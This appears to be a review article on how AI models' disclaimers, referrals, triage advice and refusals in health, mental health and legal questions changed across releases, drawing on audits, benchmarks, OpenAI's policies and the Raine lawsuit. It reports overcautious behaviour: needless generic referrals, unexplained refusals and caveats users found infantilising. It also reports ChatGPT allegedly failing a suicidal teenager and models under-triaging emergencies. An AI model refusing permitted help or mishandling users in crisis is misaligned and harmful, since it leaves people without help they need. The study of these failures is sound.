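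The search for set phrases may also have detected disclaimers more reliably in older models, whose disclaimers often began with "As an AI language model". A newer model might write "this is general information and can't replace an examination", which a search for statements about the AI could miss. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many disclaimers their search missed, so the zeros in the table may be slightly too low.

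The comparisons within each developer are much stronger evidence than the yearly averages because they use the same questions, asked over the same few weeks. The disclaimer rate for questions falls at all four developers in the table. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in about 395 of 1,500 answers and GPT-4.5 in none, a difference far too large to be explained by chance or a few missed phrases. We can safely conclude that explicit disclaimers had become rare in API answers to health questions by early 2025, but this doesn't show that models had stopped sending people to doctors.

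### Referrals in answers to patients

Grok 3 never gave a disclaimer in Sharma and colleagues' test. A few months later, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) found that 89% of Grok 3's answers told the patient to see a medical professional, without a condition such as "if it gets worse". The two tests used different questions, so their results can't be combined into one rate, but Grok 3 could evidently refer patients to a professional without giving a disclaimer.

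Reis started with a public collection of more than 100,000 online exchanges between patients and doctors. A doctor screened 1,000 of the patients' messages and kept 227 in which someone described undiagnosed symptoms, had not yet seen anyone in person, and asked for advice. A doctor and a psychologist then graded the urgency of these messages, judging that online advice would be enough at first for 77, that 110 needed an outpatient visit, and that 40 needed timely or urgent care in person. On 5 July 2025, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 each answered all 227 messages, giving 908 answers in total.

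The study graded these answers on a five-step scale: no disclaimer or referral, a general disclaimer, advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or worsen, plain advice to see a doctor, and advice to do so urgently. Each answer received only the highest grade that applied. An answer with both a disclaimer and a referral counts only as a referral, so the study does not measure how common disclaimers were.

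About 97% of the answers contained some form of referral, and for every model the advice became firmer as urgency rose (p < 0.001). Of the 160 answers to high-urgency messages, 156 gave at least plain advice to see a doctor. DeepSeek V3 gave plain or urgent advice in 74% of its answers, compared with 88% or 89% for the other three models, and gave no referral in 7%.

These totals don't show how differently the two models gave urgent advice. GPT-4o gave it in only 23 answers, two of them to low-urgency messages, so at most 21 of the 40 high-urgency patients received it. Claude Sonnet 4 gave urgent advice 87 times. Even if it did so for all 40 high-urgency messages, at least 38 of the other answers went to people who needed only an ordinary appointment. GPT-4o also told most of the low-urgency patients to see a doctor. A referral that nearly everyone receives does little to help a patient decide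 whether to go, so a later fall in the overall referral rate could be an improvement if it happened among the 77 low-urgency messages.

GPT-4o was also the judge model. Reis chose it from five candidates after two doctors had graded 240 of the answers. Weighted kappa, the measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The doctors' agreement with each other ranged from 0.583 to 0.756, depending on which model had written the answers. GPT-4o's agreement with the doctors ranged from 0.415 for Grok 3's answers to 0.707 for DeepSeek V3's.

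GPT-4o's errors as judge were systematic. It chose the middle step, advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or worsen, less often than the doctors did. If it labeled conditional advice as unconditional, the figures of 88% and 89% are too high. Claude Sonnet 4's lead over Grok 3 was significant by GPT-4o's labels but disappeared in the sample that doctors had graded.

The study is a good baseline for later tests because Reis published all the messages, answers and grades, but it covers a single day, so it does not measure drift. Only Claude Sonnet 4 was a dated snapshot, so anyone who repeats the test may get different versions of the other three models.

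### Hedging and emergency referral in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations, each with grading criteria written by doctors. The conversations fall into seven themes, including "responding under uncertainty", which covers hedging, and "emergency referrals". A judge model checks which criteria a reply meets. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is the total divided by the highest possible total, with negative results counted as zero.

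*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each theme. In the hedging example, a user demands a final cause for a headache and refuses to say anything more. A reply earns 5 points for suitable hedging and 5 for answering while recommending professional advice. In the emergency example, a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure keeps falling. A reply earns 10 points if it tells the clinician to call for help within the first two sentences, and loses 10 if it never does. Advice on fluids earns 7 points and a specific dose of clotting factor earns 8. The reply mentioned fluids but didn't tell the clinician to call for help or give a dose, so it scored −3 out of 25, which counts as zero.

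A theme score is therefore different from a referral rate. A new model could raise its emergency score by getting more doses right while telling the same number of people to call an ambulance. The hedging score is a little easier to interpret, but in the headache example half the points are for an answer with a referral.

The overall HealthBench scores of OpenAI's models have fallen as well as risen. On the benchmark's 1,000 hardest conversations, GPT-5 scored 0.46, GPT-5.1 0.40 and GPT-5.2 0.42, according to Ravichandran and colleagues, who built a competing medical assistant. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, also did slightly worse on HealthBench than the model it replaced. OpenAI had promised fewer unnecessary caveats in that release (*GPT-5.3 Instant System Card*, 2026). Removing useful hedges along with useless ones would lower a HealthBench score, but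 so would many other changes, and only the scores for each theme could show the cause.

The next Instant model reversed the decline. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, did substantially better than GPT-5.3 Instant on a combination of health tests that includes the newer HealthBench Professional. The two models are consecutive releases, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) notes that there was no GPT-5.4 Instant. Doctors who reviewed 3,500 answers also found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or a needed referral less often than older models, and less often than doctors who wrote their own answers with internet access. This is the most direct evidence from OpenAI that referral improved between releases. But the announcement gives no rates for missed referrals and no scores for the two themes, and it doesn't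 mention unnecessary referrals.

*MedPsy* (2026) reports some of the newest theme scores, for a small medical model with four billion parameters. The model scored 81.67 out of 100 on emergency referrals, its strongest theme, and 76.33 on responding under uncertainty. On the hard conversations, these scores fell to 62.33 and 61.00. They are not comparable with OpenAI's scores because *MedPsy* used a different judge model.

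In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score the same replies from 20 models to the 610 HealthBench conversations relevant to mental health. The judges ranked the 20 models almost identically, but the most lenient judge gave scores about 0.12 higher on average than the strictest.

That is larger than any change they found between recent models. Kimi K3, from Moonshot, scored 0.568, down from 0.627 for Kimi K2.6. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591, down from 0.620 for Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.610, down from 0.624 for GPT-5.5. The first two falls are clear because the judges and conversations were the same for both models, while the third is marginal. Over a longer period, scores have risen strongly, from 0.176 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.512 for GPT-4.1.

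Flathers and colleagues also counted refusals and found very few. Opus 5 refused 10 of the 610 conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric drugs and requests from clinicians about patients. Fable 5 refused three, all about diseases such as Alzheimer's, and the other 18 models refused none. Refusals don't explain why Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5, since leaving them out widens the gap from 0.029 to 0.037.

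*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating emergency judgement. It uses 453 conversations from the emergency theme for which most of the doctors had agreed on one category. Of these, 139 were emergencies, 134 were not, and 180 were conditional on facts that the user had not given. In September 2026, five models assigned a probability to each category, with their reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. They rarely raised false alarms. GPT Luna chose emergency care for six of the 134 non-emergencies, GPT Sol for three, and the other models for one or none. The models were less reliable on the conditional cases, recognising between 61.7% and 85.6% of them.

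A second test in the same paper followed patients as they revealed more information. At 37 points in the test, the right step was to ask a question before recommending care. GPT Sol, the best of the five models, chose that step at only ten of them. In both tests the models chose from set options, so the results reflect their judgement but don't show what they would have written to a patient.

### Triage tests of ChatGPT Health

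In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people in the United States connect their medical records. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of it in *Nature Medicine* the following month. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the researchers wrote 60 patient descriptions from 21 areas of medicine and ran each in 16 versions, for 960 responses. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and gender. Three doctors had independently decided how urgent each case was.

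The scale had four levels: stay at home and monitor, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the doctors had in 52% of the emergencies, and more urgent care in 65% of the non-urgent cases. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) describes the people in those non-urgent cases as wrongly told to seek immediate care, but on this scale, the 65% could also include people told to see a doctor within weeks. The article also reports that alerts about suicide sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases and failed to appear in higher-risk ones.

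*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the released data to show that the 52% represents 33 errors in 64 responses to just four case descriptions. Two described asthma attacks and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. A doctor who reviewed the cases for the paper did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department at once.

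The original prompt also required a single letter as the verdict and forbade clarifying questions. To see what difference this made, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 60 descriptions on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia. For the four emergencies, the six models together under-triaged at these rates:

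| Description | Form of answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with the original instructions | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |

For every error in the last row, the judge models had classified the advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the tested models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore anything that followed an "if". When the tested models had to answer the same message by choosing a lettered option, they chose the emergency department every time.

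The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different description of asthma, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0 and 25. Changing the format between two releases could easily produce a large rise or fall in emergency referrals.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in an emergency. But their results do not show that the product is safe, because they tested other models and a patient might stop reading at "be seen today". In about 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to go to hospital depended on something the patient had to check or report, and nobody in the study replied as the patient. Sending a scripted reply would show whether the model then gave the right advice.

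The test is also limited evidence about the present service. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May, and in July OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a wider release to users in the United States. Running the same 960 prompts again would show whether the advice had changed, even to readers who dispute the four-level scale.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied that scale to a much larger set of cases, including many from HealthBench's emergency theme. It compared 12 models on 527 cases with a clear right answer. Each model answered every case five times by choosing a level and five times in free text, from which a judge model inferred the level. The most common level in each format counted as the model's answer. The judge agreed with human labels about 75% to 84% of the time, at least as often as two people agreed with each other.

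| Model | Under-triaged, choosing a level | Under-triaged, free text | Over-triaged, choosing a level | Over-triaged, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.8% | 26.0% | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 6.8% |

All 12 models understated urgency more often, and overstated it less often, in free text than when they chose a triage level. They often opened an emergency answer with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor, and put the reasons to go to hospital further down. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate model at choosing a level, but its written answers conveyed too little urgency in a quarter of cases, including some emergencies it had identified when choosing a level.

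The two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison over time. In both formats, GPT-5.4 under-triaged less and over-triaged more than GPT-4.1, so its advice was more urgent overall. In free text, it under-triaged 43 fewer cases out of 527. This change came in a period when OpenAI was promising users fewer caveats. However, several releases lie between the two models, and Linzmayer and colleagues did not test the difference between them for significance.

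## Mental health: disclaimers, referrals and crisis responses

In 2026, AI models rarely gave disclaimers when people asked about treatment for mental health problems, but they usually recommended a professional. The main evidence is *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 35,055 answers from 41 models by eight developers. Of these answers, 85% advised seeing a professional and 11% had a disclaimer.

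The audit covers requests for treatment advice. There is less evidence on how assistants respond to people in crisis, and most of it concerns OpenAI: its published rules, its own test results and a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

### The audit of 41 models

The team wrote 19 short cases. Seventeen described conditions such as depression, anorexia and first-episode schizophrenia. The other two, a recent bereavement and a period of ordinary stress, were controls in which treatment was probably unnecessary. Each case had three versions: a clinician describing a patient in clipped medical notes, a caregiver describing a relative in plain English, and a patient typing hurriedly about themselves. Each version ended with one of five questions. One asked what the model would recommend, and the other four asked whether it would recommend a medication, a therapy, a procedure or an app, respectively.

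Every model received each of the 285 prompts three times through the API, with no system prompt. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, recorded separately whether each answer advised consulting a professional and whether it had a disclaimer.

The models gave referrals in 95% of their answers to caregivers and patients, but in only 66% of their answers to clinicians. They gave disclaimers in 14% and 6% of those answers, respectively. All 41 models referred clinicians less often than patients or caregivers. However, the clinician named the diagnosis in all 17 condition cases and the patient in only seven, and someone with undiagnosed symptoms has an extra reason to see a doctor.

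Disclaimers were also more common for patients who asked about medication (28%) than for those who asked about apps (6%). Referrals were common even when there was little need for them. In a separate test, 29 of the models rated possible treatments for the person under ordinary stress, and "no treatment" came first or tied for first in 93% of their replies. Yet 64% of the free-text answers about that case recommended a professional. Some of these referrals may have been conditional, such as advice to see someone if the stress persisted, but the label doesn't distinguish them from unconditional ones.

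The models also often left out drug treatment until a patient asked about it, a form of caution that neither label records. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder. When asked for a general recommendation, the models suggested it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to caregivers and 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked directly about medication, the rate was 79%, so the models could evidently supply the information. They gave a dose in 70 of 240 mentions of the drug to clinicians and in 4 of 265 mentions to caregivers and patients. A new release could start or stop naming the drug to patients without any change in its rates of refusals, disclaimers, hedges or referrals.

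### How reliable the labels are

Two people independently coded each of 200 answers to check the judge. On disclaimers, the judge agreed with the coders 92% of the time, and the coders agreed with each other 93% of the time. On referrals, the figures were 82% and 77%.

Since most answers contain a referral, the coders and the judge would often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this and uses the same scale as kappa. Alpha between the judge and the coders was a fairly good 0.70 for disclaimers, but only 0.44 for referrals. The coders' alpha with each other on referrals was lower still, at 0.39. Much of the problem is therefore that people disagree about what counts as advice to see a professional.

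The coders found referrals in 74% of answers and the judge in 85%. If we treat the coders as correct, these figures and their 82% agreement imply that the judge caught about 95% of the real referrals but correctly labelled only about 44% of the answers without one. The judge would then measure a true fall of 10 points in referrals as a fall of about 4, by the formula given earlier for judge errors.

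We can't apply this correction to each model, because the judge must make more errors on some kinds of answer than on others. If it always reported referrals in 56% of the answers without one, its overall rate could never be below 56%, but it reported 18% for Claude Opus 4.5's answers to clinicians. Small differences in referral rates between models could easily come from the judge, while differences in disclaimer rates are more trustworthy.

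### Changes within a product line

Flathers and colleagues conclude that disclaimers show no clear pattern across model families or generations. For all 41 models together, this is a fair description. Twenty-one gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave them in 91%. But a pattern does appear in the audit's own results when we follow successive releases of the same product:

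| Releases, oldest first | Disclaimers to patients | Referrals to patients | Referrals to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 | 31%, 2%, 3%, 1% | 98%, 93%, 97%, 93% | 84%, 77%, 79%, 54% |
| Grok 4.3, 4.5, 4.6 | 56%, 50%, 40% | 98%, 99%, 100% | 95%, 93%, 77% |
| Qwen Plus 3.5, 3.7 | 91%, 51% | 99%, 100% | 96%, 54% |
| Kimi K2.6, K3 | 27%, 1% | 99%, 95% | 72%, 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.8, 5 | 2%, 4%, 5%, 3% | 86%, 92%, 97%, 96% | 18%, 20%, 66%, 62% |
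| GPT-5, 5.5, 5.6 Sol | 0%, 1%, 0% | 96%, 100%, 100% | 72%, 69%, 72% |

Disclaimers to patients fell in all four model lines where they had been common. They also fell in Google's cheaper Flash-Lite line, from 30% to 4%. Disclaimer rates for the Claude and GPT models in the table never exceeded 5%, so they could not fall much.

These drops are too large to be noise. Each percentage is based on 285 answers, three to each of 95 prompts. Grok's drop, the smallest of the four, is about four standard errors if we treat every answer as independent, or a little over two if we count each prompt only once.

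All the models answered the same prompts and the same judge scored them, so this is good evidence that the newer models in these lines give patients fewer disclaimers through the API. It doesn't show why or exactly when the change came; Gemini's drop happened somewhere between versions 2.5 and 3.5. It also doesn't show what patients read when the older models were new. The team could pin only five of the 41 models to dated snapshots, so the Gemini 2.5 Flash in the audit may differ from the one Google launched, and the consumer apps add their own system prompts and filters.

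Comparing rates across studies would be much less safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health in Sharma and colleagues' test, but in 12% of its answers to patients in this audit. The two studies used different questions and detection methods, so comparing an old model's rate from the first with a new model's rate from the second could show a large decline even if there was none.

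Responses to patients included referrals more than 90% of the time for every model in the table except Claude Opus 4.5, so those rates had little room to rise. Referral rates in responses to clinicians changed much more, and in both directions. They fell in the Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Kimi lines, but rose from 20% to 66% between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8. That rise is probably real even with an unreliable judge, but it's hard to say whether it was an improvement. Useless advice, such as telling a psychiatrist to consult a psychiatrist, would count as a referral, but so would suggesting a dietitian for a patient with anorexia, which could be good advice.

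### OpenAI's rules on suicide and self-harm

OpenAI's earliest known rule on self-harm is in the July 2022 behaviour guidelines that Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*. The rule called for "a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'".

In its first Model Spec, in May 2024, OpenAI instead wanted the assistant to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis resources when applicable. The assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" and must not encourage or enable self-harm.

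In the February 2025 version, OpenAI placed self-harm in a chapter on taking extra care in risky situations. The ban on encouraging or enabling it had the highest level of authority, so neither businesses using the API nor users could override it. Both could override a separate section on mental health, which had a lower level of authority. In that section, OpenAI instructed the assistant to acknowledge the user's feelings, offer crisis resources when appropriate, and avoid diagnosing or recommending specific treatments. OpenAI also made the earlier instruction slightly firmer by stating that the assistant "should never change or quit the conversation".

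In OpenAI's examples, the assistant was still supposed to withhold dangerous information, but also to keep talking with the user. If a user asks for painless ways to die, the approved reply refuses to give any, expresses concern, refers the user to a professional or a helpline, and offers to keep listening. When another user talks about suicide, OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject.

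In October 2025, OpenAI extended the self-harm rule to delusions, mania and indirect signs of danger, and kept the instruction never to quit the conversation. In one new example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply expresses concern and recommends a professional or a crisis line, while a reply that names hardware stores breaks the rule.

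Whether the assistant should refer someone with a delusion depends on how distressed they are. If a user calmly says that newscasters can read their thoughts, the approved reply gently questions the idea and includes no referral. If the user adds that this is starting to stress them, the assistant should suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust, and give emergency contacts in case they feel unsafe. A test that counts every missing referral as a failure would mark the first reply wrong, even though it follows the rule.

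That December, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. When there is a credible risk, the assistant should intervene early and encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. It should also refuse to help them conceal harm. An update in August 2026 clarified how the assistant should handle relational conversations with teenagers.

In the audit, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were among only four models that always recommended lisdexamfetamine to patients with binge-eating disorder, even when the patient hadn't mentioned medication. This appears to conflict with the mental health section's instruction not to recommend specific treatments. But users can override that instruction, and a patient who asks "What would you recommend for me?" has arguably done so.

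### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT sometimes offered Adam crisis resources but often did not, and that OpenAI's systems had identified 377 messages with self-harm content. If this is right, a failure to detect danger was at most part of the problem.

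The family amended the suit in October to argue that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards on purpose. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI dropped the refusal rule in May 2024 to keep users engaged. They call the new instructions contradictory because ChatGPT had to stay in a conversation about self-harm without reinforcing it. They also allege that OpenAI removed self-harm from its "disallowed content" in February 2025. According to the complaint, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and his messages with self-harm language increased tenfold.

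The documents support part of this account. OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse with a rule to stay in the conversation. The alleged removal in February is less clear. Ostrovsky describes the list of disallowed content as new in that version, and notes that OpenAI left self-harm off the list but elsewhere kept the ban on encouraging it. The instruction to stay and the ban aren't strictly contradictory either, because the approved reply about suicide methods obeys both, and from February the ban had greater authority. But that reply covers a single exchange. Obeying both rules over thousands of messages with someone who is getting worse is much harder, and the mental health section gave no point at which the assistant should stop.

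The timing is weak evidence that the February revision caused what followed. OpenAI doesn't necessarily change a model on the day it publishes a new rule, and Adam might have used ChatGPT more because his condition was deteriorating. Stronger evidence would come from giving the saved conversations to the versions of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used before and after the revision, with their original system prompts.

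OpenAI did not respond when Ostrovsky asked for comment on the amended complaint. When the original suit was filed, it denied that its goal was to hold people's attention and said that since early 2023 it had trained its models not to provide self-harm instructions and to respond with supportive, empathic language. If this is accurate, OpenAI had moved away from the bare refusal more than a year before the May 2024 Model Spec that the family blames, and that document partly described what the models already did. The transcripts quoted in the complaint suggest that this training sometimes failed badly.

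Among other remedies, the family wants ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when suicide or self-harm methods come up (Los Angeles Times, 2025), which is the opposite of the instruction never to quit one.

### OpenAI's distress updates

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress more accurately, calm conversations down, and point people to crisis resources when appropriate. Later that month it published test results, which The Decoder reported as the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules:

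| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI also announced that replies that broke its rules had become 65% to 80% less common, depending on the topic. This range doesn't match the table, where failures fell by 89% for psychosis, 61% for suicide and 94% for emotional reliance. The two sets of figures probably come from different conversations. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o.

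All of these results point to an improvement, but they don't show how often ChatGPT gave a referral. A reply can break the rules by affirming a delusion, changing the subject or omitting a crisis line, and the published rates combine such failures. OpenAI also added delusions and mania to the Model Spec that same month. Psychosis had by far the lowest score before the update, and some of its rise may come from judging the older model by a standard that OpenAI hadn't written when it trained the model. OpenAI already had a detailed rule on suicide, so this objection applies less to those results. The improvement there was smaller, and 9% of the replies in that test still broke the rules after the update.

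Announcements of general progress can be hard to interpret without such figures. In August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had made significant progress over GPT-4o in avoiding emotional reliance, Fortune reported. Two months later, it gave 50% as its starting point on the same topic. OpenAI also promised in August to strengthen its safeguards in longer conversations. Single-message tests, like those in the 41-model audit, can't show whether it has kept that promise.

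OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and the company said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies for future releases. If it uses the same conversations and grading rules each time and publishes the results, they will be the first regular record of how models respond to users in crisis from one release to the next.

OpenAI made another update in May 2026, about context in sensitive conversations. The *Model Release Notes* do not include it, so anyone looking for the cause of a change in crisis replies has to check other sources too.

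### Refusals and how people experience them

Flathers and colleagues found few refusals in HealthBench-Psych, ten from Claude Opus 5 and three from Claude Fable 5. Each time, the API returned a refusal code and no text, and it did the same when the team repeated the request. A user would therefore have received no explanation or referral unless the app supplied one. The test provides little evidence about refusals in a crisis, because only 19 of the 610 conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm.

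In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how refusals affect people. They surveyed 32 people who used AI models for mental health support, 13 of whom had experienced a refusal, and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Their definition of a refusal is broader than the one used here, as it includes replies that redirect the user to another topic without openly declining.

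In the survey, participants read descriptions of refusals and rated their psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64, but this difference could easily be due to chance because there were few participants and their ratings varied widely. Both groups together rated the long-term effects at 4.07 and the short-term effects at 3.49. The descriptions came from news stories and Reddit posts, which mostly recount bad experiences, so the averages don't measure how harmful a typical refusal is.

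In the interviews, users described open refusals as shaming, and one felt he was "losing a friend" when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject. But one woman preferred an open refusal to a gentler redirection because she could at least recognise the refusal, whereas a redirection hid the safety message inside what looked like ordinary conversation. Replacing flat refusals with safe completions may have this drawback, though the evidence comes from one person who used chatbots heavily.

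Users also objected to generic referrals. One man remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and received a reply that the model couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He found this infantilising because he already knew he could see a doctor. Another user worried that calling a crisis line could bring the police to her door. But a third, who had been angry at the time, later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, so he could act on the advice.

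The professionals mostly supported referring people to human care because they considered an AI model's advice too unpredictable in a crisis, but they recognised that referrals could backfire. One said that giving someone only a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". This objection applies more strongly to the Raine family's proposal to end such conversations automatically, but it isn't decisive, because none of the interviews tested whether ending a conversation prevents more harm than it causes. Tang and colleagues also worry that legal duties to refer people to crisis lines, such as California's, will encourage standard messages that protect the company more than they help the user.

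Both groups wanted the assistant to find out more before refusing. One professional described how clinicians ask whether a suicidal person has a plan, the means to carry it out and a history of attempts, and adjust their concern upward with each answer. In OpenAI's rope example, by contrast, the approved reply goes straight to a referral. Another professional suggested asking the person which of two crisis services they would be more likely to use, because making a choice might help them act. Counting referrals would not distinguish that question from a phone number given on its own.

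## Legal and financial questions

There is less evidence on legal questions than on health questions, and even less on financial ones. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models dated between 2023 and 2026 on legal problems, and counted advice and referrals but not disclaimers. No published study appears to compare how often successive releases refuse, add disclaimers or refer people elsewhere when asked about debt, pensions or shares.

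### Where information becomes advice

Unlike the symptoms of a migraine, a tenant's rights depend on where the tenant lives. An assistant that doesn't know the user's location can easily give an answer that is correct only in another place. When the British consumer group Which? asked about travel insurance without naming a country, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all included information irrelevant to someone in Britain.

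In the United States, each state sets its own limits on who may practise law, and people who practise without a licence can face fines or jail. Anyone may give general legal information. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *A profession at the crossroads* (2024) gives the traditional definition of legal advice, which is applying legal information to specific facts.

Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, use an example from their workshops with legal experts to distinguish legal information from an opinion on a person's case. A chatbot gives information when it says that driving under the influence is illegal in Washington State, but it gives an opinion when it tells a user who drank and then fell asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car that this could count as driving under the influence. Courts don't always find this distinction easy to make. According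 to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), South Carolina's Supreme Court decided in 2014 that the website LegalZoom was not practising law, because it only helped customers fill in forms with their own answers. A chatbot does considerably more than that if it chooses the form and writes the text.

Investment advice has a similar boundary. *Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the asset manager BlackRock, explains that US regulators distinguish financial education from personalised recommendations to buy, sell or hold specific securities. Answering "What are ETFs?" (funds that trade on a stock exchange) is education. If the user then mentions that she will retire in three years and keeps all her savings in cash, recommending that she move half of them into a particular bond fund is tailored advice.

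Advice often emerges only from several replies taken together. Li and colleagues generated conversations of this kind and found that judge models detected the advice less well than when it built up steadily to an open recommendation. The reference labels also came from a language model, so the test depends on how well that model applied the rules. Still, a study that labels each reply on its own would probably miss some of this advice.

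### What legal experts wanted in 2023

Cheong and colleagues held workshops in August 2023 with 20 people, mostly American attorneys, law professors and law students. The experts read realistic questions about family, criminal, housing and employment law, and picked the best of seven kinds of reply or wrote their own. The options ranged from a content warning or a refusal to a recommendation of specific actions.

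Most experts preferred a middle option, such as giving relevant information or helping the user work through the question. Few chose recommending actions, and none chose the content warning. Several experts suggested that, to limit itself to information, an assistant should not judge the legal consequences of the user's case, recommend steps, predict who would win, or weigh the risks and rewards of a course of action.

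The experts wanted caveats more specific than "I'm not a lawyer". They thought the assistant should warn that it is working from incomplete facts and that the conversation lacks the legal protection of one with an attorney. One expert pointed out that people usually need a professional to get medical treatment, but they can file a complaint or fire an employee based on a chatbot's answer.

Several experts saw the most promise in having the AI ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. Others worried that these questions could draw out private details. One objected to having the AI sort facts and apply rules to them, saying, "You're starting to make the AI become your lawyer."

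These preferences are a useful but dated baseline. Each expert considered only two to four questions, the sample replies drew on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the experts were cautious partly because those models tended to invent cases. Experts who used AI more were more open to tailored answers. The public may want something different. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people could tell a model's advice from a lawyer's and still favoured the model's. Reminding them that the assistant is not a lawyer may therefore have little effect on how much weight they give its answer.

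### Legal answers from 2023 to 2026

Escher and colleagues built their test from 65 court decisions about unlicensed legal practice in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. In one case, an Ohio company had drafted a court document for a couple who were about to lose their home. The researchers describe the couple's situation to the assistant and ask which documents to file, then ask for help writing them, and finally for legal authorities to cite. A response counts as information if it explains the usual options, and as advice if it tells the couple what to file, supplies a template or cites a specific authority.

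Each model went through every conversation six times, three with the user's state and three without, for 26,910 replies in all.

| | Legal advice | Referral to a lawyer or legal aid |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 58.4% | 81.0% |
| Lowest model | Llama 3.3 70B, 20.3% | OpenAI's chat-latest, 38.8% |
| Highest model | DeepSeek R1, 88.5% | Gemma 2 2B, 96.0% |
| Trend with release date | Up (p = 0.004) | Down (p = 0.077) |

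The two overall rates add up to 139.4%, so at least 39% of the replies both gave legal advice and recommended a lawyer. Claude Fable 5, for instance, strongly recommended that an attorney review or draft a demand letter before the user sent it. If we count only firm referrals like this one, and not replies that just mention a lawyer as an option, the referral rate falls to 61.5%.

The rise in advice is fairly well supported. Escher and colleagues tested it by shuffling the release dates among the 23 models, so that thousands of replies from the same model weren't treated as independent evidence. They also conclude that newer models refer people to lawyers less often, but the evidence for that is weak (one-sided p = 0.077).

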